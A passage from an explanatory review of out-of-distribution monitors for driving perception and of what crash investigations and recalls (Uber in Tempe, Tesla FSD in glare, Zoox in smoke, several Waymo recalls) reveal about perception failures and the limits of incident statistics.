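The familiarity score is log p(**f**). With a single feature and one standard bell curve centred on 0, an image with a value of 0.5 scores −1.0 and one with a value of 4 scores −8.9. A normalising flow, which performed best overall, learns a more flexible density than the bell curve. Neither model needs examples of unfamiliar images or access to the detector.

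Keser and colleagues used Cityscapes as the familiar data. Like Kösel and colleagues, they define FPR95 as the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when 95% of familiar ones do. The table shows FPR95 as a percentage of unfamiliar images. The first three methods use a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.

| Monitor | Real obstacles (Lost and Found) | Objects inserted into Cityscapes | Thick artificial fog | Artificial drops on the lens |
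|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 78 | 91 | 88 | 94 |
| GradNorm (size of training gradients) | 43 | 94 | 6 | 0 |
| Swin-B trained on ImageNet, with flow | 44 | 53 | 35 | 5 |
| Swin-B from Grounding DINO, with flow | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The energy score was no better than chance, since flagging 5% of images at random would miss 95%. GradNorm recognised fog and lens drops but missed nearly all the inserted objects. The monitor based on Grounding DINO detected both kinds of change but was weaker on mild ones, missing 36% of images with light artificial fog and 35% of those with real rain.

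Keser and colleagues tested semantic and covariate shift together on RoadObstacle21 and the Indian Driving Dataset, and the same monitor flagged every image. They had expected this, since two changes move an image farther from the training data than one. The result does not show that the monitor responded to the obstacles, because the roads and cameras were also new. Separating the two effects would require photographs of the same roads without obstacles.

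A perfect score on the Indian images also means the monitor flags essentially every image there. It could alert a vehicle from Germany to unfamiliar surroundings, but the alarm would then stay on and could not signal a sofa in the lane.

Studies disagree about which method works best. Distance-based monitors did poorly in the table, but they ranked first among nine detectors on simulated and real driving images altered by artificial weather and deliberate attacks, with density-based monitors close behind. Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the network that supplies the features. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 detection methods on 56 differently trained networks and finds that performance depends as much on the match between method and network as on the unfamiliar data.

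### The cost of false alarms

A threshold that passes 95% of familiar images flags the other 5%. At ten images a second, that is 1,800 false flags an hour on ordinary roads. Consecutive images are similar, so the flags would group into fewer separate alarms, but a vehicle still could not slow down for each one.

The problem is worse when unfamiliar obstacles are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 contains one and the monitor catches 84% of them, as the best monitor did on Lost and Found. For every 1,000 images, it raises about 50 false flags and 0.84 correct ones, so about one flag in 60 is correct. Requiring several flags in a row would remove isolated errors but delay the warning.

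A monitor may still be useful for ranking images by risk. Keser and colleagues took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset, and kept only the images that the monitor rated most familiar. The table shows mean IoU.

| Images kept | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
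| 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

Accuracy rose at every step for all three networks, so the images that the monitor rated less familiar were harder. But discarding three quarters of the images raised ResNet50's accuracy by less than six points. If mean IoU is treated as a simple average over images, the discarded images would score about 42, slightly below the 43.6 for the full set. A vehicle that stopped for all of them would often stop when its segmentation was little worse than usual for that country.

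## What crashes, recalls and investigations show

Benchmarks evaluate only the output of the perception software, while accident investigators can trace an error from what the sensors recorded, through the label the software assigned, to what the vehicle did next. Each of these steps can fail separately. In several well-documented cases, the sensors registered the hazard early enough, but a later step failed.

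### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car was a Volvo SUV with a LiDAR scanner, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor faults. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency.

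Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 110 m away, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
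| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever the class changed. After most changes, it therefore treated the woman as a new, stationary object. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane. Neither prediction accounted for her walking across the road. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

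The woman belonged to a listed class but was an unusual example of it, like the cyclist with a dog on his back in Huang and colleagues' scheme. The road was familiar, since Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Darkness affected the camera most. The woman appears in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar and LiDAR had detected her.

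The software also had a label for unknown objects and gave it to the woman several times, but it treated unknown objects as obstacles only if they were already in the car's path. Class-free detection therefore needs a tracker that keeps measuring an object's speed regardless of its label.

The car could still have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. It would have covered about 26 m in that time and another 16 m before stopping, a total of 42 m. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was only about 22 m away.

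The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed to brake hard only when that could prevent a collision. The car struck the woman at 63 km/h. Without the delay, braking within Uber's limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 56 km/h, so the earlier wrong predictions and the braking limits probably mattered more than the delay.

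The SUV's factory emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, this braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

The operator had been streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when its label changes and brakes hard even when it cannot avoid the impact.

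### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

In the Tempe crash, the main failures came after detection. A US investigation of Tesla concerns failures at an earlier step, when the cameras can no longer capture the road and the software does not detect the problem.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses only cameras to detect the road and other traffic, and a human driver must supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, began a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles.

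NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which reports the findings of the first stage, identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it introduced software meant to recognise when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact.

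Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Vehicles are a familiar class, so the problem was the changed conditions rather than an unfamiliar object. NHTSA's summary has no timeline of labels like the one from Tempe, so it is unclear whether the vehicle was faintly visible in the network's input and the network rejected it, or was not visible at all.

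Tesla defends relying on cameras alone by arguing that better processing can recover what glare appears to hide. On an April 2025 earnings call, the company said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. This could work if the sensor still records detail that ordinary image processing discards. The argument is less convincing for thick dust, which can block the light from a car before it reaches the camera.

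Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash happened. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it. The agency plans to test whether the update detects poor visibility and alerts drivers in time, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The investigation was still open in October 2026, as Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports, and no recall from it had become public by early December.

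### Smoke and floodwater

Driverless vehicles with LiDAR have also had trouble with poor visibility. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, drove into the scene of an active fire. Heavy smoke hid the area, and nobody had yet marked it off with cones. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote operator.

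Zoox states in its recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026) that its software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. All 105 affected vehicles received new software on 15 July. Zoox found no other event of this kind and reported no injuries.

The company left the cause field blank, so the filing does not establish whether the LiDAR received echoes from the smoke or whether the software discarded them as noise. The hard braking means the vehicle eventually reacted to something, perhaps objects behind the smoke. A week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

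Waymo's flood recall, which covered 3,791 vehicles, concerns a hazard that the software recognised. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Transport Topics places the event in San Antonio, Texas.

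Perception may still have contributed. Cameras and LiDAR can detect the surface of muddy water but not the road beneath it, so the software may have had to act without a depth measurement. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, but if driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop once the probability of deep water exceeds about 1%. The filing does not include the probability the software assigned or how it weighed the two errors.

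While it developed a final remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its vehicles off faster roads at times and places with elevated flood risk.

Stopping a vehicle whenever its software has low confidence can also be dangerous. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that Waymo taxis stalled at unlit traffic lights during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles manually. On a fast road, a stationary car is an obstacle. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged.

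### Closed lanes, police signals and poles

Waymo's freeway recalls involved failures of both recognition and prioritisation. In April 2026, Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times because they did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the May events the software either prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone, but it does not say how many events each cause explains.

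By 29 June, Waymo had updated the software to address both causes and to slow the vehicle whenever it might be in a construction zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. But between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo recorded 11 more entries into closed freeway lanes, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Three happened after the company tightened its operating restrictions on 6 November.

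California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced a new recall on 20 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

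Unfamiliar objects probably do not explain these entries, since traffic cones are common on roads and have their own class in nuScenes. A vehicle can detect every cone correctly and still drive between two of them if it does not recognise that the row closes the lane. Average precision for cones would not reveal this failure. A familiar vehicle can also have an unfamiliar role. According to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, one Waymo tried to drive around a highway patrol car during a traffic break, in which police hold back the cars behind them.

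A second recall in November 2026 concerns a failure to remember a police officer's signal. In May, a Waymo correctly stopped when an officer at an intersection signalled it to do so. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the road immediately ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found its software did not reliably keep following a signal while the person giving it was out of sight. Tests that score one frame at a time could miss this error, just as they would miss the lost tracking history in Tempe.

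Waymo had also issued earlier recalls over fixed obstacles. In June 2024, it recalled 672 vehicles after one hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley. The software had given the pole a low damage score, so the failure was in judging how harmful the object was. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because it could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers versions released before 7 November 2024. LiDAR can miss chains and cables because they are thin, but the pole recall shows that collisions with thin objects can have causes other than missing LiDAR points.

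### One behaviour with several causes

The investigation of Waymo's behaviour around school buses shows how hard it is to trace a failure to one step. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The car had evidently reacted to the bus, but it may have lost sight of the stop arm, misread it or applied the wrong rule, errors that would look the same from outside.

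Waymo said it had finished a software fix in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026.

At least one of the later incidents involved human error. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and continued only after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics. Counting every illegal pass as a software failure would include this case, even though the car had stopped and requested remote assistance.

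### What incident records cannot establish

A failure rate needs two numbers, the failures and the encounters:

failure rate = failures / encounters

Recall filings usually report failures but not how often the vehicles met the same conditions without failing. Zoox reported one failure in heavy smoke, which is a failure rate of 20% if its vehicles met such smoke five times and 0.2% if they met it 500 times. For rare objects, a record with no failures is also weak evidence of reliability. If a fleet passes 100 overturned buses without hitting one, and the encounters are independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence (about 3/*n* for *n* encounters). No company in these cases has published encounter counts by object class, so the records can't be used to compare how well driverless cars handle different objects, such as sofas and deer.

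Near misses rarely enter the public record. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but a late detection that ends in a swerve normally goes unreported. Even more errors go unrecorded with supervised systems, because the driver may brake for a car that FSD missed in the glare. Waymo's closed-lane events are an exception because the company reviewed and disclosed them even though they caused no collisions.

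Earlier crash records can also give little warning of the next failure. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In only one, a test car that was driving itself hit an object, a bent bollard partly in its lane. These totals gave no indication of how the software treated people who crossed away from a crosswalk.

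Reports on even serious crashes may lack the necessary detail. Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports on the two fatal crashes that Popa describes. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) point to the same problem in further cases. Sometimes it is unclear whether the system was on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed that it was active. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from searching uniformly for relevant crashes. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

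These cases do not establish whether cameras alone are less safe than cameras with LiDAR. The nine Tesla crashes and one Zoox event come from fleets of about 3.2 million and 105 vehicles, respectively. Teslas drive almost anywhere under a human driver's supervision, while Zoox vehicles operate without a driver in areas the company chooses. Distance driven, weather, speed and reporting also differ. The Tesla investigation is good evidence that cameras can fail in glare and dust without a timely warning. Finding out whether LiDAR would have prevented the crashes would require recording the same scenes with both sensors or replaying them in a realistic simulation.

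### Crash rates for driverless fleets

Unlike recall filings, crash rates account for distance driven. Waymo says its vehicles have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, as Head Topics reports. The meaning of this self-reported figure depends on whether the human drivers in the comparison used similar roads under similar conditions. If the comparison is fair, the figure is stronger evidence about the service's overall safety than a handful of recalls.

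A low overall crash rate is only weak evidence that a driverless fleet handles unfamiliar objects well. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, and one involves an unusual obstacle. A driverless fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes would have five over the same distance. If three of those involved unusual obstacles, the fleet would have three times as many crashes of that kind as human drivers.

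A fleet would have to drive enormous distances to establish separate rates for rare hazards. Roughly 1.2 people die in traffic per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the same 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than this. For a hazard that causes 1% of those deaths, the distance would be about 25 billion miles.

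Operating restrictions also affect the crash rate. When Waymo keeps its cars off flood-prone roads or suspends freeway driving, the rate may fall because the cars avoid those dangers, even if the software is no better at judging floodwater or recognising a closed lane.
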